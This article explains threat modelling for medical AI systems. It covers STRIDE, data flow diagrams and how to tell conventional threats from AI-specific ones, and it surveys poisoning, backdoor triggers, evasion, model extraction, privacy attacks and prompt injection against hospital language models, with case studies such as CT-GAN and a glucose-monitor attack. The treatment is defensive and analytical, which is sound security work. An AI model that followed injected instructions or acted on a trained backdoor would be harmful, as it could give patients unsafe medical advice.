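# Threat modelling for medical AI at the conceptual design stage: conventional and AI-specific threats in one model

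## Threat modelling and the parts of a medical AI system

Threat modelling is a way to work out how someone could harm a system, and what its builders should do about it, before anyone tries. The people responsible for the system draw a diagram of it, ask what could go wrong with each part, and decide which threats need a remedy. The result is a threat model, usually the diagram and a list of threats to each part. Fuller versions also include a judgement of how serious each threat is and what will counter it. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends in guidance it revised in February 2026 that manufacturers do this throughout the design process and submit the results when they apply to market a device.

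A medical AI system contains a machine-learning model, a program whose rules are learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. The model might estimate from a patient's readings whether a disease is present. The system runs on ordinary computers and networks, so attackers can use stolen passwords or malware against it, as they can against any other hospital system. It can also fail in ways specific to machine learning, for instance if someone adds false examples to the data the model learns from. In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi (2025) include both kinds of threat in one model of a healthcare system, partly because security specialists and machine-learning specialists have tended to work separately.

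### Threat, vulnerability, attack and risk

Suppose the staff of a ward share one password for the patient records and keep it on a note stuck to the monitor. The threat is that an unauthorised person could change the records, for example by deleting the entry for a patient's penicillin allergy. The vulnerability is the weakness that makes this possible, in this case the visible shared password. If a visitor reads the note, logs on and deletes the entry, that is an attack. Risk combines the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would do. Neither seems small here, because the ward is busy and open, and penicillin can kill an allergic patient.

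*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) distinguishes threat, vulnerability and attack in much the same way, but also counts accidents as threats. FDA's definition of a vulnerability covers procedures and human behaviour as well as software faults, so the note on the monitor counts as one.

In *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*, a paper about ships, Kavallieratos, Spathoulas and Katsikas (2021) describe a threat as having to exploit at least one vulnerability, through one of several possible attacks, before it causes harm. The same threat can therefore be carried out in many ways. Giving every nurse a separate password blocks the visitor's route to the allergy record, but malware on the ward computer could still delete the same line.

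NIST, the American standards institute, likewise treats risk as typically a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. FDA, however, holds that nobody can calculate the probability of a cyberattack from past incidents, so it asks manufacturers to judge exploitability instead, meaning how easily someone could exploit a weakness.

### The steps of the method

Accounts of threat modelling divide it into different numbers of steps. Microsoft's version has five, according to *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems* (Jaal, 2024). MITRE, a non-profit research company, and MDIC, an industry consortium, wrote the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021) with FDA funding. It follows four questions from the security consultant Adam Shostack: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the team did a good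 job. The process can also be divided more finely, into six tasks.

The team starts by stating what it must protect. In a hospital, records usually have to be correct and available when a doctor needs them, as well as confidential. Many of these requirements come from laws, standards and the organisation's own policies. The team then draws a diagram of the system's main parts and the data that pass between them.

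The team then searches for threats, usually with a checklist. MITRE and MDIC advise teams to assume at this stage that existing safeguards are absent or have failed. A firewall, for example, may be misconfigured, so its presence is not a good reason to rule out a threat.

The team probably won't have the budget to address every threat on the list, so it assesses the risk of each one and then chooses remedies. It can eliminate a threat by removing the feature that creates it, or mitigate it, for example by encrypting a connection. It can also accept the risk, or transfer it to someone else, such as the hospital that will run the device. FDA is wary of transfer and wants it only where the manufacturer has told users everything relevant about the risk they are taking on. Finally, the team checks that the remedies work and looks for gaps in the threat model.

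In practice, people go back and forth between drawing the system and looking for threats. MITRE and MDIC use the example of a fictional ankle monitor that patients at risk of stroke wear at night. One of their draft diagrams shows service ports on the device but doesn't connect them to any user. Somebody must use those ports, perhaps a technician at the factory, and until the diagram includes that person, the team may never ask what a stranger could do with the same access.

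Not every published threat model covers all six tasks. Jaal and Bahsi identified the threats and left risk and remedies to later work.

### STRIDE and attack trees

Most of the work on medical AI uses the STRIDE checklist, named after the initials of six types of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg, who worked on security at Microsoft, described it in an internal article on 1 April 1999. Microsoft's Security Task Force wanted every product team to apply it during design. Outsiders could not read the article for more than a decade, according to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, but Microsoft did publish the method. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) explained it to outside programmers and paired each type of threat with the security property it violates. The hospital examples below come from MITRE and MDIC.

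| Type of threat | What someone does | Property violated | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be another person or another part of the system | Authentication: the system knows who its users are | Logging on as another nurse with borrowed credentials |
| Tampering | Changes data or software without authority | Integrity: only the right people make changes, and only in the right ways | Changing patient data to incorrect values |
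| Repudiation | Does something and then plausibly denies it | Non-repudiation: users cannot deny what they did | Denying that a patient received a prescribed treatment |
| Information disclosure | Exposes information to people who should not see it | Confidentiality: only the intended people can see the data | Sending health data over an unencrypted Bluetooth link |
| Denial of service | Stops legitimate users from using the system | Availability: the system is ready when people need it | Flooding a blood-oxygen sensor with bad pairing requests |
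| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers beyond those the system's rules allow | Authorisation: the system grants or refuses each user access | Using a flaw in a web portal to see every patient's data |

Beginners have the most trouble with repudiation. MITRE and MDIC suggest looking for places where money or legal liability depends on who did what. Hospitals have many such places. For example, if a nurse and a patient disagree about whether a dose was given at midnight, someone will want a log that neither could have altered.

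The types also overlap. The patient who gets into everybody's data through the portal has gained privileges they were not meant to have and has also caused an information disclosure. This example is milder than the elevation of privilege Kohnfelder and Garg had in mind, in which an ordinary user gains enough control to wreck the entire system. These distinctions don't matter much in practice. Hernan and colleagues advise, "Don't get too hung up over the terminology," and MITRE and MDIC similarly say that the point is to get the threat written down somewhere. Some types make more sense for certain parts of a system than for others, which helps to keep the list manageable.

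Kohnfelder and Garg wrote about Windows, Office and web portals. Their examples include forged e-mail and viruses, but none involves a program that learns from data. Anyone who applies STRIDE to a medical model therefore has to work out what tampering or disclosure would mean for a training set or the model itself.

The attack tree, which is often used with STRIDE, also appeared in print in 1999, though Schneier had filed a patent application on the idea in December 1996. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root of a branching diagram and the ways of reaching it underneath. Some of these are alternatives, and others are steps that the attacker must combine. To open a safe, for example, a thief might pick the lock, cut through the door or learn the combination, and each of these can branch again.

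### Reading a data flow diagram

STRIDE requires a diagram of the system, usually a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. An external entity is a person or system outside the builders' control, such as a patient, a doctor or a phone's app store. A process is running software. A data store is any place where data is stored, such as a database or a file. A data flow is an arrow showing data moving between the other elements, and a good label names both the data and the connection.

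The shapes vary by author. MITRE and MDIC draw a process as a rounded rectangle and a data store as a drum, while Hernan and colleagues use a circle for a process and a pair of parallel lines for a data store.

The team draws trust boundaries over these elements as dashed or dotted lines. A trust boundary, which Jaal and Bahsi call a security boundary, marks a place where data pass between parts that should not automatically trust each other. It records an assumption the team has made and, unlike a database, need not be an actual component of the system. A login screen, a firewall or a locked door often suggests that a boundary belongs there.

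Trust also depends on the task. Hernan and colleagues observe that a person who trusts a dentist with their teeth probably would not trust the same dentist to change their spark plugs. Similarly, a hospital might rely on a patient's phone to display readings but still have good reason to check the readings the phone sends.

### What a medical AI system contains

Jaal's thesis describes a remote-monitoring service that has most of the important parts of a medical AI system. A patient at home wears sensors for blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen. A small controller gathers the readings and sends settings and software updates to the sensors. The patient's smartphone app displays the readings and passes them to the hospital. In a radiology department, a scanner would replace the sensors, and there might be no patient app.

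At the hospital, the central healthcare system receives the readings and connects the other parts. It stores electronic medical records in a central database and retrieves them for doctors and patients. It also supplies the raw data the hospital uses to build its model, and later queries the model for predictions.

Building and running the model has its own cycle, which engineers call the machine-learning life cycle. Published versions differ. Jaal combined one from the European Union's cybersecurity agency with another from software practice, left out business planning, and arrived at three stages: data processing, model development and model operation.

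Data processing turns raw records into data a model can learn from. Staff or software remove irrelevant rows, deal with missing values and label each example with the right answer, such as whether the patient turned out to have the disease. They also pick out the features, which are the measurements that seem informative.

Model development consists of training and tuning. In training, an algorithm uses part of the labelled data to build a model whose answers match the labels. Developers typically try several methods and compare their errors on validation data, which they have held back for this purpose. In tuning, they adjust hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not change, such as the number of layers in a neural network. Jaal and Bahsi treat training and tuning separately because a large organisation may assign them to different teams on different machines.

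The finished model goes into the model registry, the store that holds trained models with their versions and metadata, and this is where operation begins. In Jaal and Bahsi's system the central healthcare system sends a patient's data to the registry as a query and gets a prediction back. (Some program has to run the model to produce that prediction, and their diagram folds it into the registry.)

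Performance monitoring then checks the model's decisions at regular intervals against cases with known answers. A model can perform worse over time even if nobody changes it. The hospital may begin to treat older patients than those in the training data, or a new brand of sensor may read slightly high. Engineers call such changes concept drift. A faulty software update can also make the model perform worse.

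Finally, the clinician reads the prediction and decides what to do. Patients may also see recommendations through the app. How much the clinician sees depends on the design. In MITRE and MDIC's ankle-monitor example, the doctor logs in to a web portal that shows a summary of the raw readings next to the algorithm's analysis, so the doctor has at least some chance of noticing if the two do not match.

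In this system, a reading sent to the model as a query today may become training data for next year's version, as Jaal allows. A false reading could therefore mislead a doctor now and later distort what the next model learns.

### Three ways to obtain a model

A hospital does not have to do all of this itself. Jaal and Bahsi, drawing on a report by the Estonian Information Systems Authority, distinguish three arrangements. The hospital can use an external service, sending data over the internet to a model that another company maintains and getting predictions back. It can install a model that someone else has made, perhaps as part of a commercial product such as imaging software. Or it can train a model in-house, with its own data and staff.

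The choice changes both the system diagram and the threats to consider. With an external service, patient data leave the hospital, which then depends on the provider's administrators and on the isolation between the provider's customers. With an installed model, the main concerns become the supply chain and whether updates are authentic. In-house training gives the hospital control of the whole life cycle, but also exposes all of it to anyone who breaches the hospital's security.

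Both Jaal's thesis and the paper with Bahsi assume in-house training because it involves the most machine-learning parts. Their diagrams therefore include more parts than many hospitals would need. A hospital that buys predictions from a supplier has no training process of its own to draw, but attackers could still target the supplier's.

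## Conventional and AI-specific threats: definitions and borderline cases

A conventional threat, such as a stolen password or malware, would exist even if the system contained no machine learning. An AI-specific threat exploits how a model learns from data or how it responds to inputs. Jaal and Bahsi call these threats "adversarial", after the field of adversarial machine learning.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), limits the field to attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems." NIST recognises that attackers can also target the computers a model runs on, but leaves those attacks to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. A hospital's threat model has to include both kinds of attack, so its builders need a way to tell them apart.

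### Sorting the two kinds

Jaal classifies a threat as conventional if all elements of the attack are conventional, and as AI-specific if any element involves an attack on machine learning.

Suppose a rival company wants the hospital's model for predicting heart disease. It could break into the model registry and copy the file, as it might copy a payroll spreadsheet. Jaal and Bahsi count this as a conventional threat. The company could also send the model thousands of invented patient records, save the answers and train a copy on them. This threat is AI-specific because the model's answers reveal how it behaves, even to someone with no access to the file. The rule works well here, and the difference matters in practice because encrypting the file would hinder the first attack but not the second.

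The rule works less well for changes to a model. Jaal classes replacing the model in the registry with a malicious one as conventional, and altering the existing model, which the thesis calls "model reprogramming", as AI-specific. Yet according to the thesis, both attacks exploit weak access control at the registry and pose the same danger to patients. It is also unclear whether altering a model takes more machine learning than replacing it. An attacker who wants a replacement that misses tumours in only a few chosen patients will probably have to train it, which is clearly a machine-learning element. But an attacker can alter a model without knowing any machine learning, by overwriting part of the model file with random numbers.

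Vassilev and colleagues place the boundary differently, counting both direct changes to a trained model and a supplier's maliciously designed model as kinds of poisoning.

Jaal's treatment of data has a similar problem. If an attacker intercepts and changes patient data on the way from data processing to training, the thesis calls this data poisoning, which is AI-specific. If the attacker changes the same data one step earlier, on the way into data processing, the thesis calls it a problem of data trustworthiness, which is conventional. The same false blood-sugar reading could end up in the training set either way.

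The thesis always classifies denial of service as conventional, since flooding a model with queries is much like flooding any other server. Vassilev and colleagues also list energy-latency attacks, in which the attacker's queries make a neural network use unusual amounts of time or power. These attacks seem to be AI-specific.

Some of the trouble is just vocabulary. In conventional security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a computer, while in machine learning it is a hidden response that an attacker has trained into a model. When an expert reviewing Jaal's work raised backdoor attacks, Jaal left them out of the list as not specific to AI. In a later paper with Bahsi, Jaal concedes that such attacks could also target model development.

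So the rule is good enough for tagging a list of threats, but nobody should put much weight on the tags. A more useful question is whether the attack would still work if a programmer had written the model's rules by hand. Copying or replacing the file would still work. Poisoning would not, since a handwritten program learns nothing from patient records. (This test isn't watertight either. Someone could rebuild a short handwritten dosing formula by asking it enough questions.)

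Tagging each step of an attack as conventional or AI-specific also helps. If an attacker logs in with a stolen password and then adds false training examples, the whole attack counts as AI-specific under Jaal's rule, although a second login check might have stopped it.

### What attackers want, know and can do

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks mainly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They treat predictive AI, which makes estimates such as a diagnosis, separately from generative AI, which produces content such as text or images.

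An attacker may target a predictive system's availability, integrity or privacy. Breaking availability stops people from getting timely and reliable answers. Violating integrity makes the system give answers that suit the attacker. Compromising privacy lets the attacker learn about the training data or the model. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

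Machine-learning researchers use "privacy" and "availability" in ways that can mislead a security specialist. They say "privacy" where a security specialist would usually say "confidentiality", and they apply it to the model owner's secrets as well as the patients'. They also use "availability" more broadly than it is used in STRIDE. A diagnostic model whose answers have become useless for everybody counts as an availability failure, even if the server is running normally.

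*SoK*, a survey of security research on medical AI by Chang, Liu and colleagues, connects these goals to people a hospital might deal with. A patient might falsify symptoms to get sick leave or avoid a stigmatized diagnosis. A clinician might manipulate a model's output to justify unnecessary tests. A competitor might want to steal or discredit the model.

What attackers can achieve depends on what they control. Vassilev and colleagues list control over the training data, the model's parameters, its source code and the inputs to the finished model, as well as the ability to send queries and read the answers. They also ask whether the attacker can choose the labels on training examples, because many attacks are harder without this ability. Chang and colleagues add access to explanations, because some medical systems show why the model reached its prediction and an attacker can learn from that.

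Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can only use it as an ordinary user would. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when an attacker knows what type of neural network a hospital uses but not its parameters. White-box experiments help show how bad an attack could get, but they are weak evidence about what an outsider could do.

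In the medical experiments below, the researchers assumed that the attacker already had the necessary access. For example, they measured what an attacker could do with control of the training data, but did not examine how the attacker would gain that control.

### Poisoning

In poisoning, the attacker interferes with training, usually by adding false examples to the training data or changing real ones. Availability poisoning makes the model worse for everybody. For example, a crude model might recommend the average dose in its training data, which covers ten patients who each took 5 mg. If an attacker adds two invented patients who each took 15 mg, the recommended dose rises to 6.7 mg, a third too much for every future patient.

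The simplest method is label flipping, which means giving training examples the wrong answers. It may take a large share of the data to do much damage this way, so researchers have also used optimisation to find the most harmful false records. In symbols, the attacker chooses a set of false records P to

maximise E(θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P).

Here D is the honest data, L is the training error, θ\* is the model the hospital ends up with, and E is that model's error on real patients. The hospital minimises L on the data it has. This problem is nested inside the attacker's, which is to pick data that make E as large as possible.

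Jagielski and colleagues applied this idea in 2018 to regression models, which predict a number such as a dose. Their attacker could add records to the training data and had either full or partial knowledge of the system. According to Jaal, the poisoning changed patients' dosage by 139% on average. A dose cannot fall by more than 100%, so the poisoned model must have more than doubled the dose for at least some patients. Jaal doesn't give the share of false records or say how the changes were spread across patients, so the figure is good evidence that the attack can work but doesn't show how much harm a typical attack would do. The figure also measures changes in the model's recommendations, which a doctor might have questioned.

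Jaal reports that in an earlier study, from 2015, Mozaffari-Kermani and colleagues poisoned five healthcare datasets, using different learning algorithms. This makes it less likely that the weakness is limited to regression.

People tend to notice this kind of attack. A model that doubles doses will probably do badly on the hospital's own test cases, which will lead someone to investigate.

Targeted poisoning is harder to spot because it affects only chosen cases. Suppose a model is right for 94% of patients, and an attacker makes it wrong for a group that makes up 1% of them. Overall accuracy falls to 93% at worst, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. Jagielski and colleagues proved an impossibility result about subgroup attacks of this kind, and Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted poisoning in general as notoriously hard to defend against.

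An attacker who can choose the labels needs only a few mislabelled examples to poison a model. In a hospital, though, a pathologist may label every slide, leaving the attacker no control over the labels. Researchers have therefore developed clean-label attacks, which alter the examples themselves and leave someone else to label them. Researchers had tested nearly all the targeted clean-label attacks reviewed by Vassilev and colleagues on images only, so it is uncertain how well these attacks would work on blood tests and medical records.

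Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to respond to a trigger. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen. In a medical version, a small mark in the corner of a chest X-ray might make the model report healthy lungs. The hospital's usual tests would miss the backdoor because none of the test images has the mark. But the attacker needs influence over the training data and later over the X-ray as well. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other attack that requires both.

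### Evasion

An attacker who uses evasion leaves the model alone and changes its input. The aim is usually to find a small change that produces the wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example" for such an input, set the problem up roughly as follows:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t.

In this formula, x is the original image, δ is the change to it, f is the model and t is the answer the attacker wants. ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, so when it is small, the changed image looks much the same to a person.

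Small changes to an image can alter a model's output because their effects add up across many pixels. For example, a simple model might multiply each pixel by a weight, add up the results and report disease if the total is above zero. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels. If a typical weight is 0.1 in size, and an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.001 in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by about 5. A score of 3 becomes −2, and the model no longer reports disease. Deep neural networks are much more complicated, and one proposed explanation for their vulnerability is that they rely on patterns in the image that people don't use.

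An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which direction to change each pixel in to do the most damage. An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate this from the model's answers, but recent methods can often do so with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, find an input that fools it, and try the same input on the real one. This often works, partly because different models tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

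In 2021, Rahman and colleagues carried out evasion attacks on deep-learning systems for COVID-19 that ran on networked medical devices. Jaal cites the attacks as successful but gives no error rates. Evasion is the field's most studied subject. Chang and colleagues found that, of 109 studies of medical AI security, about 39% dealt with evasion, about 36% concerned diagnosis from images, and only about 2% concerned predicting disease risk.

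This matters for a system like Jaal's, where the patient wears only three sensors, because three readings give an attacker far fewer places to hide a change than 50,000 pixels do. The attacker could change a dangerously high blood-sugar reading to a normal one, but that would fool a handwritten alarm just as well as a model. The change is therefore ordinary tampering by the handwritten-program test, though it would probably count as evasion on Jaal's list.

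Attackers outside the laboratory seem to use crude methods. In a study described by Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial system that detects fraudulent web pages from their appearance. They found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, not by solving an optimisation problem.

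### Model extraction

Model extraction means rebuilding a model from its answers. For a very simple model, this takes only school algebra. If a risk score is a constant plus one weight times the patient's age plus another weight times their blood sugar, an attacker can find the three unknown numbers with three suitable queries. Logistic regression, a common way to estimate the probability of a disease, is nearly as easy to extract if the model returns an exact probability p, because ln(p/(1 − p)) is also a weighted sum of the patient's features.

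An attacker can copy a larger model by training a new one on its answers to queries. Tramèr and colleagues were the first to demonstrate model theft, against several online machine-learning services. They copied models including logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks, and needed only the ability to send queries. The services were general-purpose, so the experiment isn't medical evidence, but the basic method doesn't depend on what the model predicts.

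Jagielski and colleagues showed that extraction cannot produce an exact copy of a model, and that even a copy that always gives the same answers is, in general, computationally prohibitive to find. But a thief who wants to sell cheap predictions can still use a copy that agrees with the original most of the time.

Stealing a model immediately harms whoever paid for it. Patients have more reason to worry about what follows, because anyone with a good copy can practise evasion on it in private. Jaal and Bahsi describe a version in which an attacker eavesdrops on the hospital network and builds the copy from the queries and predictions that pass between the central system and the model, without sending any queries of their own.

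### Membership inference and reconstruction

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on people with a rare disease, then anyone in the training data has that disease. Homer and colleagues introduced the idea in genetics, for statistics computed from genomic data.

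The attack is possible because a model usually fits its training examples better than new ones. Yeom and colleagues, who tried their method on healthcare data among others, used the model's loss, a measure of its error on a record. If the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of p, a standard measure of the loss is −ln p, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and 0.80 gives a loss of 0.22. The attacker compares the loss with a threshold, such as the average loss on the training data. If that average is 0.05, the attacker would guess that the patient with the 0.99 prediction was in the training data and the patient with the 0.80 prediction was not.

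This is only a guess, though, because some patients are easy to diagnose, and the model will be confident about them whether or not it was trained on their records. More elaborate attacks account for this by training extra models, some with the record and some without it, to measure how much difference it makes. The attacker also has to know quite a lot about the patient already, because they need the record to query the model with it.

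In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover what the records contain. Jaal cites 2014 work by Fredrikson and colleagues showing that someone with a model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. One simple way to carry out such an attack is to run the model once for each possible value of the marker and keep the value that best fits what is already known about the patient, such as the dose they take.

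It is debatable whether that amounts to recovering training data. If a gene affects how people respond to a drug, a good model will reflect it, and the same method may work on patients whose records the hospital never used. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks that infer one sensitive fact from partial knowledge of a record separately, as attribute inference. Recovering a whole record usually requires much stronger access. Balle and colleagues did it with a neural network, but they assumed the attacker already knew every other record in the training data. Haim and colleagues used the model's parameters.

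Differential privacy is the best-understood protection against both membership inference and reconstruction. It adds randomness to training so that no single patient has much influence on the result. Formally, take any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results. A training procedure M has differential privacy with parameter ε if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

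When ε is close to zero, the two probabilities are nearly equal, and an attacker can learn almost nothing about whether the record was there. A small ε also tends to make a model less accurate, so people often choose a large one. The 2020 US census used an ε of 19.61, which allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about 330 million. The real leakage may be far smaller than this worst case, but the guarantee is very weak. Differential privacy also gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data, not the model.

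### Conversational threats

Everything so far applies to models that take in readings or images and return a prediction. Hospitals can also use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to answer questions or suggest treatments. For these systems, Nagaraja and Bahsi's *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* adds a third class, conversational threats, which work through the text the model receives from its users or from outside sources.

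The main example is prompt injection. In the direct form, a user types instructions that override the developer's. In the indirect form, the attacker puts instructions in something the model will read later, such as a web page or a document. For example, a false instruction in an online medical reference might lead the model to recommend the wrong drug to a patient. Both forms are possible because the model receives instructions and data as text through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone enters database commands where a program expects ordinary data.

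Nagaraja and Bahsi say they introduced the class to distinguish attacks on conversational interfaces from adversarial threats in general. This makes sense for their system, because the hospital in their case study runs a third-party language model and doesn't train or fine-tune it. They therefore leave poisoning of the training data to the supplier's contract, and the hospital mainly controls the text going in and the answers coming out. The remedies also fall to different people. Security staff can filter the prompts, while data scientists could fine-tune a model to refuse bad ones.

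Conversational threats are a subset of AI-specific threats because they exploit how a model responds to inputs, just as evasion does. Vassilev and colleagues include prompt injection in their taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, and Chang and colleagues list it with evasion and poisoning as an attack on integrity. Keeping the separate label is reasonable because it reminds people to look at the conversation, as long as nobody takes it to mean that language models are exempt from other AI-specific threats, such as poisoning and extraction.

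The boundary with conventional threats is also blurry here. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe an attacker who gets a language model to include a malicious script in its answer. If the patient portal displays the answer without checking it, the script can run and expose health data. The attack begins with a prompt but ends as an ordinary web attack, which a web developer could stop without knowing anything about language models.

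Chang and colleagues' medical evidence on this point is a news report, not a controlled experiment. It suggests that fairly simple jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) could make a medical AI give harmful or misleading recommendations about prescriptions. The jailbreaks probably required no more access than any user of the system has.

The table below follows Vassilev and colleagues on the access each attack needs and the property it violates. The clinical consequences are examples, and most would occur only if nobody noticed the mistake.

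| Attack | Access needed | Security property violated | Possible clinical consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Control of part of the training data | Availability | Wrong doses for patients in general, until staff withdraw the model |
| Targeted poisoning | Control of part of the training data, with or without the labels | Integrity | Missed diagnoses in one small group of patients |
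| Backdoor poisoning | Control of part of the training data and of later inputs | Integrity | A scan with the trigger comes back as healthy |
| Evasion | Control of an input, plus knowledge of the model or the ability to query it | Integrity | A wrong diagnosis for the patient whose data the attacker changed |
| Model extraction | Ability to query the model | Privacy (of the model) | None directly, but the copy makes evasion easier |
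| Membership inference | Ability to query the model, plus the patient's record | Privacy (of the data) | Someone learns that a patient has the condition the model was built to study |
| Reconstruction | Ability to query the model or read its parameters, often with partial knowledge of the data | Privacy (of the data) | Exposure of genetic or other health information |
| Prompt injection | Ability to query the model, or control of something it will read | Integrity, privacy or availability; also misuse | Unsafe medical advice, or disclosure of another patient's data |

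## Whether AI-specific attacks depend on a prior intrusion

Jaal argues that AI-specific attacks need some form of conventional attack beforehand, so "they can not be separated," and gives this as a main reason to put both kinds of threat in one model. For example, anyone who wants to poison a hospital's training data has to reach the data first. The conventional attack is usually an intrusion, which means gaining access to a device, network, account or data store without authorisation, such as by stealing a password or by walking into an unlocked scanner room and plugging something in.

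The argument has four steps:

1. An AI-specific attack requires access to something: the training data, the model, its inputs, or a channel for sending queries and reading the answers.
2. In a hospital, outsiders do not have that access.
3. An outsider therefore has to break in first, by conventional means.
4. A threat model that covers only conventional threats, or only AI-specific ones, therefore leaves out part of the attacker's route.

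An AI-specific attack requires a prior intrusion only if outsiders lack the access it needs. In the system Jaal modelled, they do lack it, because the hospital trains the model on its own records and only the hospital's own software queries it. Jaal also treated the patient's sensors as trusted and left chatbots out of the study. These choices were reasonable ways to keep a master's thesis manageable, but they excluded many of the people who could attack a model without breaking in.

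### From "need" to "may"

Jaal states the dependence most strongly in the abstract and introduction of the thesis, writing that AI-specific attacks "need" a conventional one. In the chapter that lists the threats, Jaal writes that they "may also need" one. A year later, Jaal and Bahsi wrote that conventional attacks "may be a precondition for adversarial attacks in most attack campaigns", but they don't count any campaigns to support "most". On the next page, they say only that this happens "in various situations", which is easier to defend. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) makes a weaker claim still, treating access to the training pipeline or data as one of three alternative preconditions for poisoning a model.

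Jaal's list of threats gives the claim some support. It includes eight AI-specific threats, each with a conventional way in. An attacker could poison the training data by intercepting it on the network or by getting malware onto the machine that prepares it. Intercepting a query would make evasion possible. For model extraction, membership inference and reconstruction, the attacker could impersonate the central healthcare system so that the model registry answers their queries. Weak access control could let someone alter the model itself.

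So a conventional attack would help with all eight. But there may be other ways to carry them out, and Jaal didn't look for any.

Jaal and Bahsi's own example has the same gap. A hospital might limit how many queries an account can send. An attacker who needs thousands of answers to copy a model might then have to get round the limit by conventional means, but one willing to spread the queries over a few months might not need to.

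### Changing CT scans inside a hospital

The most complete demonstration of the argument is *CT-GAN*, by Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019). A hospital gave them permission to test whether an attacker could add lung cancer to a CT scan, or remove it, after the scanner produced the image and before a radiologist saw it.

They waited one night until the cleaning staff opened the doors, then found the scanner room. They connected a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, between the scanner's workstation and the hospital network, and hid it under a floor panel. The installation took 30 seconds. They could control the device over Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

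To test the device, the researchers scanned a medical dummy. The scanner's workstation sent the scan across the network twice, and the device could read it both times. One of the transmissions was supposed to be encrypted, but the scan inside it was in plain text. Within ten minutes, the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

Mirsky and colleagues made their forgeries with generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks in which one makes fake images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so that the fakes gradually improve. One pair was trained on 169 large lung nodules of a kind that suggests cancer, and another on 867 tiny harmless ones. A lung scan can contain more than 157 million points, far too many for such a network to handle at once. Their program therefore cuts out a small cube, fills in the middle with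 or without a tumour, and pastes the cube back, a process that takes milliseconds.

Three radiologists then read 100 scans, of which 70 were forgeries. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had a fake tumour, and found no cancer in 94% of those whose real tumour had been removed from the scan. After Mirsky and colleagues told them about the attack, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancer and 87% of those with cancer removed. An AI model for lung-cancer screening misclassified every forged scan.

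The intrusion was necessary here because the researchers had no other way to reach the scanner's output. It was easy in the one hospital they tried. Elsewhere, an attacker might not have to visit in person. A quick internet search found 1,849 medical-image servers and 842 servers for storing and distributing scans that were visible to anyone online.

The attack was less clearly AI-specific. The forged tumours fooled people as well as software, so the attack would work in a hospital with no medical AI. If an attack counts as AI-specific only when it would not work against a handwritten program, this one is ordinary tampering that uses AI as a tool. Still, a device that can paste a tumour into a scan can presumably also make the much smaller changes used in evasion attacks, so the route into the hospital would be the same.

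### Raising the readings of a glucose monitor

The second chain starts in the patient's home. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) examines apps that help people with diabetes decide how much insulin to take. A sensor on the body sends glucose readings to the phone by Bluetooth. A model predicts the patient's glucose level 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the app recommends a dose or passes it to an insulin pump.

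The attacker wants the model to predict high glucose when the patient's level is normal or low. The patient then gets insulin they don't need, which can kill them. The attacker uses a known weakness in Bluetooth to intercept and change the readings sent from the sensor to the phone. The attacker has also broken into the phone, where they can see the patient's meals and insulin doses but cannot change them. They know nothing about how the model works inside.

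Elnawawy and colleagues used a program that searches for false readings that will push the prediction up. They kept the readings below the highest level in their data, 499 mg/dL, and above the usual threshold for high glucose, which is 125 mg/dL for someone who is fasting and 180 mg/dL after a meal. The data came from six people with type 1 diabetes, over eight weeks. Success varied a lot from patient to patient:

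| Patient's real glucose level | Success if fasting | Success after a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

The researchers carried out only the last part of this chain. They relied on earlier work for the Bluetooth break-in and altered recorded data rather than a live signal. The model in the commercial app they had in mind is secret, so they used a published one. They knew of no real attack on such a system.

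As with the CT scans, much of this is ordinary tampering, since the false readings would fool a handwritten rule too.

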